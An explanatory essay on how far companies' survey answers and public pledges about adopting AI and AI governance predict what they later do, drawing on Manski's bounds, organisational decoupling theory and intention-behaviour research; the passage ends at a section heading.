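# How well companies' stated plans predict their adoption of AI and AI governance

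## What companies are asked, and what a forecaster needs to know

Many business surveys now ask companies whether they plan to use artificial intelligence (AI), and whether they plan to set up AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, committees, assessments, audits and certificates an organisation uses to control its development and use of AI. A stated intention is a company's answer or announcement that it will do something by some future time. Forecasters who want to know how common an AI policy or certificate will be in two years often start from stated intentions, partly because the practices are too new to have a long record. How useful these intentions are depends on how often companies carry out their plans and on what companies without plans do in the meantime.

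In a typical example, A-LIGN (2025), a company that sells compliance audits, reported in January 2025 that 76% of its survey respondents planned to pursue an AI audit or certification within two years. To forecast the share of companies that will hold a certificate by January 2027, a forecaster would need to know which companies the roughly one thousand respondents represent, whether the 76% includes companies that already had an audit, and whether asking an auditor for a price counts as "pursuing" certification. The forecaster would also need to know three things that are harder to find out: how many of the planners will finish on time, how many of the other companies will get certified anyway, and where to look up the result.

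### What AI governance consists of

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) summarises academic definitions of AI governance as covering the tools, rules, processes, procedures and values meant to keep an organisation's AI lawful and ethical. The paper's own model separates the organisation from the individual AI system. This distinction affects how to count companies that have adopted AI governance, because a company can have a strategy and a statement of principles even if nobody has assessed any of the AI systems it runs.

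The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more concrete. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. A company that wants certification must write an AI policy and assign roles, as Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, run internal audits and hold regular management reviews. An outside body can then certify the result. Each of these steps can be measured in more than one way.

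Survey estimates of how many organisations have a written AI policy vary widely. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy and another 30% had a limited one, so the share with a policy is 38% or 68%, depending on whether limited policies count. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, cites a figure of 98% from the accounting firm EY, which surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Company size probably explains part of the difference, and perhaps so does asking executives instead of the staff who have to follow the policy. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, reports that 59 of 65 interviewees either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. One firm proves little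 about others, but a forecaster has to decide in advance whether a policy that staff cannot describe counts as adoption.

Roles and committees raise a similar problem. Companies often have a written policy but no dedicated staff until AI becomes central to their strategy, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which draws on a survey that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran in spring 2024. In that survey, 77% of organisations were "currently working on AI governance", while IAPP puts the share with an AI governance committee at 39%. Even the lower figure may overstate how many have effective oversight, because a committee can exist and meet without any record that it has changed a decision to deploy a system. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, treats this as the main weakness of such structures.

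Impact assessments vary in depth and coverage. Many organisations add a few AI questions to their existing privacy assessment, and a company that has assessed one system out of forty can truthfully say it does impact assessments. The term "audit" covers an even wider range of practices. In A-LIGN's *The State of Compliance 2026*, some organisations were seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification, some were adding AI controls to an audit they already undergo, and others were assessing themselves. These routes differ greatly in cost and in how much they tell an outsider.

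ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) defines certification as assessment by a third party, so a certificate looks like the firmest item, but it covers only a stated scope and needs upkeep. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covers four named AI services, and AWS went through its first follow-up audit a year later.

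### Five kinds of statement

Reports on AI in business often mix five kinds of statement that a forecaster has to keep separate. A practice is what a company does now, an expectation is what it thinks will happen, a plan is what it has decided to do, a pledge is what it has promised in public, and a requirement is what it must do because of a law or a customer.

An expectation is a company's prediction about itself, and it may come true without the company deciding anything, as when a supplier adds AI to software the company already uses. Some expectation questions also count companies that already have the practice. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), for example, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Expectations are still informative. Among organisations in the IAPP survey that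 did not use AI but expected to within a year, 76% were already working on governance, against 30% of those that did not use it and had no such expectation. But expectations are weaker evidence than plans of what a company will do. In the same survey, 98% of organisations anticipated needing more people for AI governance, while 8% were recruiting. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a company can reassign existing staff, but a forecaster who read the 98% as a hiring plan would have greatly overestimated hiring.

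A plan implies that somebody has chosen a course of action, but survey wording often leaves unclear whether anyone has. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, observed that questions in surveys of household purchases used the words "plan", "intend" or "expect", and that analysts treated the answers as one measure.

Outsiders can read a pledge and hold the company to it, which they cannot do with an anonymous survey answer. But companies choose the wording of their pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which AI developers set out how they will manage severe risks. The AI company Magic received 10% on the use of external auditors because it wrote only that outside advisers would "potentially" be involved in evaluations, a promise it could keep without consulting any.

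Requirements depend less on the company's own wishes than the other four do. Mäntymäki and colleagues rank the outside pressures on a firm roughly from most to least binding: law, self-regulation, then pressure from stakeholders such as investors and customers. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found in interviews that regulated industries such as defence get much of their governance from outside, while business-services firms with no regulator have to devise their own. A-LIGN (2026) reported that 80% of companies using AI already receive customer questions about how they manage its risks, although a question binds a company far less than a contract condition does. Where a law applies, its deadline and the likelihood of enforcement will usually be a better guide to what a company will do than its survey answers.

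Published figures that merge two kinds of answer most often merge practice with plans. A-LIGN's 2025 survey found that 90% of respondents "have an AI compliance policy or are working on one". That could mean that 80% had a policy and 10% were working on one, or that 20% had one and 70% were working on it, and the two cases call for very different forecasts. When A-LIGN surveyed 1,043 people later that year, 33% had no AI compliance strategy. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a strategy is not quite a policy, but it would surprise anyone who took the 90% to mean that nearly every company already had a policy. Some published figures fit none of the five kinds. In Schellman's *New Report* (2026), a survey of 525 US professionals by a firm that certifies companies, 90% of organisations had set aside money for AI governance and 74% believed they could pass an audit, but neither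 figure measures what they had put into practice.

### The accounting identity

Once practice and plan are separate, a little arithmetic connects today's survey to the later outcome. Sort companies into those that have the practice (adopters), those that lack it but plan it (planners), and everyone else. Three rates then describe what happens by the target date. The retention rate is the share of adopters that still have the practice. The conversion rate is the share of planners that have it by then, and the unplanned adoption rate is the share of the remaining companies that take it up anyway. It follows that

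later share = adopters × retention rate + planners × conversion rate + everyone else × unplanned adoption rate.

This equation is true by definition as long as the set of companies stays the same, with no closures or new firms. Juster used a two-group version for households, in which the overall purchase rate is the average of the rates among people who did and did not intend to buy, weighted by the size of each group. For governance, we need a third group, companies that already have the practice, because they can drop it.

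Suppose 30% of companies have an AI policy, 20% plan one and 50% do neither. Let retention be 0.95, conversion 0.4 and unplanned adoption 0.05 (invented numbers, chosen to be easy to follow). Then

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.285 + 0.08 + 0.025 = 0.39.

The share of companies with a policy rises from 30% to 39%. Dividing that nine-point rise by the 20% of companies that planned to adopt a policy gives a net yield of 45%. The net yield is a little higher than the conversion rate of 40% because unplanned adopters (2.5 points) outnumber the companies that dropped their policy (1.5 points).

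Taking every plan at face value would have given a forecast of 50%, which can be exactly right even when most planners fail to adopt a policy. If retention stays at 0.95 and conversion at 0.4, but unplanned adoption rises to 0.27, the three terms become 28.5, 8 and 13.5 points, which sum to 50. Net yield is then 100%, although 60% of the planners still have no policy. Similarly, in the household surveys Juster studied, people who had reported no intention to buy made most of the purchases, largely because there were so many of them. Group size matters in the example too, where one extra point of unplanned adoption adds half a point to the total, while one extra point of conversion adds only a fifth of a point.

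Retention figures deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Food and Drink Technology's *AI investment surges ahead of safeguards* (2025) describes a study by BSI, the British standards body, based on two polls of more than 850 business leaders. The share of executives whose organisation included AI risks in its broader compliance obligations fell from 60% to 49% in six months. If both polls accurately represented the same companies, at most 82% (49/60) of those with the practice kept it, and fewer if any new companies took it up. It seems more likely that the respondents changed, or read the question differently the second time, than that so many companies dropped the practice.

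Real surveys seldom publish figures for all three groups, but a survey of 185 business-transformation leaders comes close. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 46% of organisations in the survey had an AI governance policy and 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one. The other 27% presumably had plans or did not know. Applying the invented rates from above gives a later share of about 56% and a net yield of 36%. The net yield is nine points lower than before, even with the same conversion rate, because there are more adopters that could drop their policies and fewer uncommitted companies that could adopt one. Before applying one survey's net yield to another, a forecaster should check that the groups are of similar size.

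### Why a fresh sample each year hides the conversion rate

Many surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which a new sample answers the same questions each time. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys* that this design can measure only net change, which is the change in the total. To measure gross change, which counts every individual move in either direction, researchers must survey the same respondents again.

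In the worked example, a repeated cross-section would show 30% with a policy and 20% planning one in the first round, then 39% with a policy in the second. That is enough to compute the net yield of 45%. But all of these combinations fit the same results:

| Retention rate | Conversion rate | Unplanned adoption rate | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 39% |
| 100% | 45% | 0% | 39% |
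| 95% | 15% | 15% | 39% |
| 80% | 75% | 0% | 39% |

With no outside information about retention or unplanned adoption, the conversion rate could in fact be anything from zero to 100%.

Re-interviewing the same respondents removes the ambiguity. The analyst cross-tabulates their first and second answers in a turnover table (*Panel Studies*) and calculates how often each first answer was followed by each second answer. Juster (1964) used re-interviewing to study American households in *Anticipations and Purchases*. In April 1958 more than 24,000 households answered a questionnaire about their buying intentions and agreed to let researchers match their later replies by reference number. About 20,000 replied again six months later, so Juster could calculate separate purchase rates for those that had and had not intended to buy. A survey can also combine the two designs by re-interviewing part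 of its sample and recruiting the rest afresh. *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys* (2023) analyses this combined design.

Net yield may be enough to forecast the total. The conversion rate matters for questions about particular companies, such as a supplier that has promised its customers a certificate by next year.

### What a survey figure has to beat, and what settles the question

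A forecaster can also ignore the plans and predict that the share will stay where it was last measured. Meteorologists call this a persistence forecast. They often use it as the standard for judging other methods, especially over short periods, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *persistence forecast* entry. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, showed that it is a harder test of a weather forecast's added value than a random reference is.

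In the worked example, persistence predicts 30% and misses by nine points, while taking plans at face value predicts 50% and misses by eleven. In general, face value beats persistence only when net yield is above one half. Below that, a forecaster would do better to ignore the plans unless they had a sound way of discounting them. Persistence does badly when a practice is spreading fast, so the recent trend is a fairer baseline in that case. But the trend can be hard to determine. Bacudo reports that adoption of AI governance policies "increased by 7%" over the year, which would mean a rise from 39% if the increase is in percentage points and from 43% if it is relative.

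Each of these forecasts also needs a resolution source, the dataset or document that will settle whether it came true. A repeat of the same survey will do if the wording and the sampled population stay the same. For certificates, certifiers keep records, but the public totals have gaps. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide counts for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. A forecast about certification also has to say whether it counts certificates or sites, which the survey reports separately. For the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, it reports 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites.

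The other candidate is CertSearch, the online register of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members oversee certifiers. IAF (2024) estimated that the register held about half of the roughly 2.4 million certificates that then existed, and made uploading mandatory from October 2024. It also detects an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year, which is a good reason not to settle a forecast from companies' own websites. A complete register could show how many AI certificates exist in January 2027, but not what the 76% in A-LIGN's survey went on to do, because A-LIGN did not publish respondents' names.

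## What theory says a stated plan can reveal

In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989), the economist Charles Manski worked out how far people's behaviour can differ from their stated intentions even when they answer honestly. He assumed a "best case" in which respondents judge the odds correctly and report the more likely outcome. Most real respondents will do worse, so the best case sets an upper limit on how much a yes/no answer can reveal.

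### The best case

Suppose a survey asks companies that have no AI certificate whether they will have one in two years. Each respondent knows some of what matters, such as the budget and the board's attitude, but not whether a large customer will demand a certificate or the project's manager will leave. Given what the respondent knows, the company has some probability p of getting certified. Manski assumes that respondents know p accurately, so that about 70% of companies with a p of 0.7 get certified. Respondents say "yes" if p is at least one half and "no" if it is lower. This is the best prediction they can give if only two answers are available and a mistaken yes is as bad as a mistaken no.

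Every company that says yes then has a probability between 50% and 100%, so the conversion rate must also lie between 50% and 100%. Among companies that say no, the unplanned adoption rate must lie between zero and 50%. If a share q says yes, the later share with a certificate has these limits:

lowest later share = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = q/2

highest later share = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = (1 + q)/2.

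In A-LIGN's survey q was 0.76, so even in the best case the share that later acts could be anywhere from 38% to 88%. About 20% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, which gives a range of roughly 10% to 60%. Most of those businesses were already using it, so the share currently using AI is a much better guide to later use than the range.

The range is always 50 points wide. A yes rules out the lower half of the probability scale and a no rules out the upper half, so either answer leaves a 50-point range for that company. Averaging over companies gives a range of the same width, whatever the mix of answers. Splitting the sample by size or industry doesn't narrow the range, because each group's range is also 50 points wide.

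The position of the range does depend on q. When 76% say yes, the later share can be up to 38 points lower than the stated figure but at most 12 points higher. When 20% say yes, it can be up to 10 points lower or 40 points higher. A forecaster who takes plans at face value can therefore overestimate a popular plan by more than they can underestimate it, and the reverse is true for a rare one. In Manski's most extreme example, every respondent has a 51% probability of following through. Yes is the best prediction for each of them, so they all say yes, and about half follow through.

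Researchers have often treated gaps between stated plans and behaviour as mistakes. Manski discusses the demographers Westoff and Ryder, who found that 40.5% of women surveyed in 1970 intended to have more children and that 34% had more in the next five years. Westoff and Ryder suggested that the women had failed to foresee how unfavourable the times would be. But the best-case range for 40.5% is roughly 20% to 70%, which includes 34%, so the women may have judged their chances accurately.

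Results that fall outside the limits also show that the best case is false. Manski compared what young Americans who had left high school in 1972 expected to be doing in October 1974 with what they then did. Among the men, 80% of those who expected to be working were working, as were 42% of those who did not expect to be, and both figures are within the limits. But only 16% of the men who expected to be taking vocational courses were taking them, which is below the 50% minimum. Manski declined to guess why. For AI governance, a conversion rate below 50% would likewise mean that at least one of the assumptions had failed.

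Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would remove much of the difficulty, because in the best case the average stated probability equals the expected share of companies that later adopt. Adding an "uncertain" option helps less, since respondents may differ in how unsure they have to be before they choose it. Asking what a company would do if it had to decide today is different from asking what it expects to do later. A manager might favour certification now and still expect the company to drop the idea once the auditor quotes a price.

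### What happens when the assumptions fail

The limits apply to the share that actually adopts only if companies' outcomes are reasonably independent, so that chance differences average out. Suppose every company puts its chance of certification at 60%, because certification depends entirely on whether lawmakers keep to a deadline. All of them say yes, which gives a best-case range of 50% to 100%. Every company gets certified if lawmakers keep the deadline, and none does if they postpone it. The expected share is 60%, which is inside the range, but the actual share could be zero, which is outside it. A larger sample would not help, because the same decision affects every company in it.

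*Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (Das, Dominitz and van Soest, 1998) found this problem in real data. It extended Manski's method to questions with several ordered answers and applied it to Dutch households' expectations about their income between 1984 and 1989. The data contradicted the best case in at least four of the five years studied, and on average people underestimated their future income. The data could not show whether the households' expectations were wrong or unexpected changes across the whole economy had affected their incomes for several years in a row. A forecaster with one governance survey and one follow-up would find it even harder to tell these explanations apart.

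Another problem with company surveys is that the person answering often does not make the decision. Manski's limits still apply, because they cover predictions of any yes/no event, including events the respondent does not control. A compliance manager who judges the board accurately is therefore as good a respondent as the board. But managers usually know less than the board, which can widen the gap between plans and outcomes. If 60% of companies will get certified and no manager can tell which ones, every manager should say yes, because each company is more likely than not to be certified. If well-informed directors of the same companies answered instead, close to 60% would say yes.

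The limits fail when the manager's beliefs are wrong. The lower limit fails when managers overrate the board's enthusiasm and say yes at companies that will probably do nothing. The upper limit fails when managers say no because they have not heard that the legal department has already booked an audit, which the company will probably finish. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that companies often spread authority over AI across legal, compliance, risk and technology departments. If so, both errors seem likely.

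Some respondents will also say yes because it looks better. If a share f of the sample does this, the honest share of yes answers is q − f, and the range becomes (q − f)/2 to (1 + q − f)/2. With 76% saying yes and 26% of the sample exaggerating, the range is 25% to 75%. Forecasters rarely know f. If it could be anything up to the full 76%, the lower limit falls to zero but the upper limit stays at 88%, because exaggeration can only mean that fewer companies are likely adopters than the survey suggests. Forecasters can therefore still get an upper limit from an inflated survey, provided no common shock occurs.

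### Adopting a policy without applying it

Manski's analysis treats each respondent as one person with one set of beliefs. Sociologists who study organisations have a different reason to distrust company plans. A company may benefit from having or promising a policy even if the policy doesn't change anybody's work.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, posts, programmes and policies) from what its staff do every day. Earlier theories held that organisations adopt formal structures to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations also adopt them because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a properly run organisation. Adopting them therefore brings legitimacy and resources even if it does not improve efficiency.

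The rules are general, so they may not fit the work of a particular organisation. A curriculum that the government mandates, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular school. An organisation that followed the rules strictly would harm its work, and one that openly ignored them would lose its legitimacy, so organisations keep the formal structure but let staff work informally. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. They also expect such organisations to avoid inspection, because an inspector might find that the work doesn't match the structure. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

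Meyer and Rowan say a company can also handle the conflict by promising reform. A company accused of careless AI use can announce a governance programme for next year, and the announcement helps it today whatever happens next year. They regard this as only a partial solution, because the company is in effect admitting that its current arrangements are inadequate. Still, some plans will have served their purpose before anyone starts to carry them out. Westphal and Zajac describe share buyback programmes of this sort in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*.

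Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, a company has a rule that it will assess every AI system, but nobody does the assessments. In means-ends decoupling, staff assess every system and file the forms, but the assessments do little to make the systems safer. Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling more common and more consequential. They expect it to make internal structures ever more complicated, cause constant reform and divert resources from the organisation's main goals.

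The distinction between a policy-practice gap and a means-ends gap matters to forecasters because only the first affects the number of adopters. When companies don't follow their written policies, the number depends on whether a written policy is enough to count as adoption. With a means-ends gap, a forecast that 40% of companies will conduct impact assessments can be exactly right even if the assessments achieve nothing.

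Organisations that use the same name for their plans may also do different things in practice. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 93 of the nonprofits had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The documents leaders called strategic plans differed enormously. Some organisations had adopted planning because a funder required it, and some struggled to carry out their plans or failed to.

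Dishonesty explains only part of the gap between what companies say and what they do. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes without intending to. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people who work on AI often have genuine ethical commitments, which the constraints of their jobs and institutions narrow or defer. If these studies are right, making a survey anonymous will fix only part of the problem, since many respondents sincerely believe in plans that their companies will not carry out.

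### Why governance may be more exposed than AI use

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling to be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. If they are right, plans for AI governance should be less reliable than plans to use AI. A company that buys an AI system to handle customer queries saves money only if it uses the system, and it can compare costs before and after. Much of the benefit of governance is accidents that do not happen, which are hard to count, but a company may win over customers and regulators as soon as it announces a policy. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for promoting an image of ethical conduct for the sake of reputation (*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, 2025). Frimpong gives the example of advisory committees that cannot veto a system, but the paper is conceptual and has no data on how common they are.

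The difference is one of degree. Meyer and Rowan include technologies among the things organisations adopt to look modern, and a company can announce an AI project to impress investors and then abandon it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the best overview of AI governance in practice, supports part of the theory. It reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that the work had become more professional and that companies increasingly adopted toolkits and guidelines, but that training was limited and organisational support uneven. That looks more like incomplete implementation than policies adopted only for show. A forecaster cannot use the review to estimate how many companies decouple their policies from their practice, because 106 of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants.

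### Cheap and costly statements

Economists ask what a statement costs the company that makes it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, sets out the standard theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence. Outsiders can learn something about a company's quality from an action if it is expensive enough that low-quality companies will not imitate it. The paper classes net-zero pledges and endorsements of voluntary frameworks as "cheap talk", which is communication that is free for the sender.

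In an invented example, a certificate brings in extra business worth $100,000. A company that already keeps good records of its AI systems can get certified for $60,000, while one with no records would have to spend $150,000. Only the first company gains by getting certified, so customers can infer from the certificate that a company keeps good records. Announcing a plan to get certified costs either company almost nothing. If the announcement attracts any business, both companies will make it, and customers can't use it to tell which one keeps good records.

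An answer to an anonymous survey doesn't bind the company either, but the company gains little by giving a false one. Carelessness is a more likely problem, and Das and colleagues mention that some economists object to all such data because respondents have no incentive to report their expectations accurately. A company making a public pledge will have thought hard about the wording, but it has an obvious reason to make the pledge sound good.

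Companies can make their statements more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns promises between states, distinguishes costly signals from steps that make a promise hard or impossible to break. A company's nearest equivalent to such a step might be a sales contract that lets the customer leave if the company isn't certified by a given date. Such a contract would be much better evidence that the company will follow through than a budget, which it could still spend on something else.

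### How symbolic policies can come to bind

A company may adopt a policy for show and later come to follow it. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* applies this idea to corporate-responsibility standards. A company that adopts a standard gives observers something to judge it by, and critics can name and shame it if it fails to comply. The argument depends on critics being able to see the failure, and the paper points out that oil spills and clear-cut forests attract far more public concern than personnel structures do. Critics may notice when an AI system wrongly rejects job applicants, at least if the applicants find out, but they won't see that a committee never meets.

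Pressure to carry out a policy can also come from the staff hired to run it. Their careers and professional standards depend on the policy, so they may push for the resources to do it properly. Meyer and Rowan similarly noticed that staff who publicly support the official structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Auditors add to the pressure by asking for records, but this may change daily practice without doing much for the policy's purpose. Bromley and colleagues observe that employees come to accept auditors' demands for information even when the work has no link to performance or undermines it.

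The available evidence favours a moderate version of the counter-argument. *Decoupling Among CSR Policies, Programs, and Impacts* used a rating agency's data on about 1,000 large companies and found that decoupling was far from complete. Companies with detailed policies, targets and strict deadlines took more action on social and environmental issues, and companies with even a weak policy took more action than those with none. This does not prove that the policies caused the action, because companies that already meant to act may write better policies, but a forecaster can still use the correlation. Brandtner's *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* compared nonprofits' survey answers with their website text and found that professionalism and evaluation helped to keep the two consistent.

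If symbolic policies do eventually constrain what companies do, some companies will carry out their stated plans late. A company with a written policy and a newly hired manager after two years would count as a failure in a survey taken then, but might count as a success in one taken after five years.

### Predictions to test

These theories start from very different assumptions, but together they suggest four conditions under which a plan should be more reliable.

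Plans should come true more often when the survey takes place close to the deadline, because less can still go wrong. A fair test would ask about the same deadline at different times, such as two years and six months before it. Comparing short-term plans with long-term ones would be misleading, because short-term plans also leave less time to finish. In the fertility data, for example, 66% of women who intended to have more children had one within about five years, but only 41% of those who intended to have their next child within two years did so.

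Companies that have signed a contract with a certifier should carry out their plans more often than companies that have only a budget, and those more often than companies with neither. The spending may only identify the companies that were already serious, rather than cause them to follow through, but that is enough for a forecast.

A plan that names a specific act, such as certifying a named product under ISO/IEC 42001, should be more reliable than a plan to "strengthen AI governance". To test this, researchers would have to judge both kinds of plan by the same definition of adoption. Otherwise the vague plans will appear more reliable, because almost anything fulfils them.

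A company's plans should be more reliable when outsiders can check whether it carried them out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends clear wording and public verification for much the same reason. Companies' own announcements are a poor way to check, because some companies exaggerate and others leave out what they have done. *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence* found that companies with a prominent environmental certificate sometimes kept quiet about it, apparently because they feared looking like hypocrites. A better test would compare companies that all plan impact assessments but differ in whether their customers will ask to see the documents. Comparing plans for certificates with plans for internal assessments would be unfair, because certificates are harder to get.

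## Studies of individuals and buyers

Psychologists and market researchers often ask people what they intend to do and later check whether they did it. Most of these studies concern exercise, health and shopping, so the subjects are individuals and households, not companies. Sheeran and Webb (2016) conclude in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Forecasters could use that figure to discount companies' stated plans, but whether it applies to companies depends on how researchers arrived at it.

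### Changing people's intentions

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it than people who don't. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour across 422 studies. But some of this correlation may not be causal. For example, being fit may make people more likely both to intend to exercise and to exercise.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore pooled 47 experiments. Each experiment randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, and compared their later behaviour with a control group's. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. If the treated group exercised 20 minutes a week more than the control group,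 and the standard deviation was 40 minutes, d would be 0.5.

On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64%.

If intention and behaviour have a correlation of 0.53, raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by about 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. Sheeran and Webb present the smaller change in behaviour as a warning against relying on correlations, but the correlation may be a fair guide to the modest effect of changing an intention, unless the treatments also affected behaviour in other ways.

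A forecaster needs to know the conversion rate, which is the share of people who planned to act and then did, and none of these numbers measures it. Dividing 0.36 by 0.66 gives 0.55, but that ratio compares two average changes and does not show that people carried out 55% of their intentions.

### Who fails to follow through

Researchers sort people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies of 3,899 people and examined whether they reached the level of exercise that public health guidelines recommend. A 2023 update pooled 25 samples with 29,600 people.

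| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to exercise and did not | 36% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to and did not | 21% | 26.0% |
| Did not intend to but did | 2% | 4.2% |
| Published gap | 46% | 47.6% |

The gap is the share of intenders who did not act. For 2013, it is 36/(36 + 42), or 46%. The same calculation for 2023 also gives 46%, slightly less than the published 47.6%, probably because the researchers pooled each figure separately. Either way, a little over half of intenders acted.

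Nearly all the mismatches between intention and behaviour came from people who intended to exercise and didn't, who accounted for 36 of the 38 percentage points of mismatch in 2013 and 33 of the 37 in 2023. Forecasters still can't ignore people without plans. In Juster's data on car purchases in 1964, 32 of the 300 households that reported no intention to buy a car (11%) bought one within about six months. The rates of unplanned exercise were similar, at 9% (2/23) in the 2013 data and 14% in the 2023 data. But the households without plans made 32 of the 67 car purchases in the sample (48%), while people with no intention to exercise made up only about 5% of those who exercised in the 2013 data.

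Group size again explains the difference, since about a quarter of the people in the exercise studies did not intend to exercise, while about three quarters of Juster's households did not intend to buy a car. Governance surveys can resemble either case. Suppose half of planners and a tenth of other companies adopt a practice. If 76% of companies plan to adopt it, as in A-LIGN's survey, planners contribute 38 percentage points to the overall adoption rate and the others contribute about 2. If only 20% plan to, planners contribute 10 points and the others contribute 8.

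The exercise figures probably overstate how often people who plan to start something new follow through. The four groups do not separate people who already exercised from those who would have to begin, so someone who has jogged for ten years and intends to continue counts as a successful intender. In a business survey, this would mix the retention rate with the conversion rate, and the conversion rate among beginners could be well below half.

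Intentions also seem to predict behaviour better when people report that behaviour themselves. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions and people's sense of control together explained 26% of the variation in self-reported exercise, but 12% when researchers measured exercise objectively. Most follow-ups of governance plans would have the same weakness, because the same company would report both the plan and whether it had been carried out.

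### When intentions hold

The best single predictor of whether people will carry out an intention is whether they still have it when asked again. Across seven studies of exercise that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were not. Sheeran and Webb think several other factors matter mainly because they make intentions more stable. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) found that commitment and a lack of competing goals also helped people carry out their intentions.

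Asking people once about their intentions does not show whether those intentions are stable, and exercise intentions are quite changeable. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, cite research in which about half or more of the variation in intentions was within the same person over time rather than between people. This is partly why they object to the four-way table, which gives each person one intention and one outcome.

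Specific goals lead to better performance than vague ones, and people are more likely to do what is easy. They tend to underestimate how hard something will be, which makes asking them about it less useful. Sheeran and Webb also report that intentions based on a person's own beliefs predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure.

People who tell others that they intend to become a certain kind of person may then do less to become one, because having the intention noticed can make them feel that they already are that kind of person. Reporting progress seems to have the opposite effect. In 138 experiments that encouraged people to monitor their progress, behaviour improved by an average of d = 0.40, and the improvement was larger when people wrote their progress down or made it public.

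Another effective technique is an if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance how to respond to a particular opportunity or obstacle ("if it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go to the gym"). In 94 studies, people who made such plans did better than people who had only an intention, by an average d of 0.65. That such a brief plan has such a large effect suggests that many failures to follow through have little to do with insincerity.

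### Plans to buy

Companies that sell consumer goods have relied on stated intentions for decades. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a survey in which 70% to 90% of market research clients regularly used them. Some buyers abandon their plans because they lose a job or a new model arrives late, and others buy a car they hadn't planned on because their old one breaks down.

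Purchase intentions can still improve a forecast. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that intentions could predict sales better than extending the past trend. Averaging forecasts from several methods, with equal weights, was more accurate still, with errors about a third lower than those of the trend alone. An earlier study had reached the opposite conclusion about intentions. All the products in the 2000 study also had a sales history, which most AI governance practices lack.

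In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, a 1997 working paper later published as a journal article, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for a specific brand or model than for a general type of product. Juster likewise observed that households that had reported an intention to buy accounted for a smaller share of purchases over longer forecast periods.

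By the standards of market research, A-LIGN's question is close to the worst case for predicting sales, because it does badly on all three conditions. If the respondent had ISO/IEC 42001 in mind, the product had existed for little more than a year. The question also covered a two-year period and a category broad enough to include any AI audit or certification.

### Juster's probability scale

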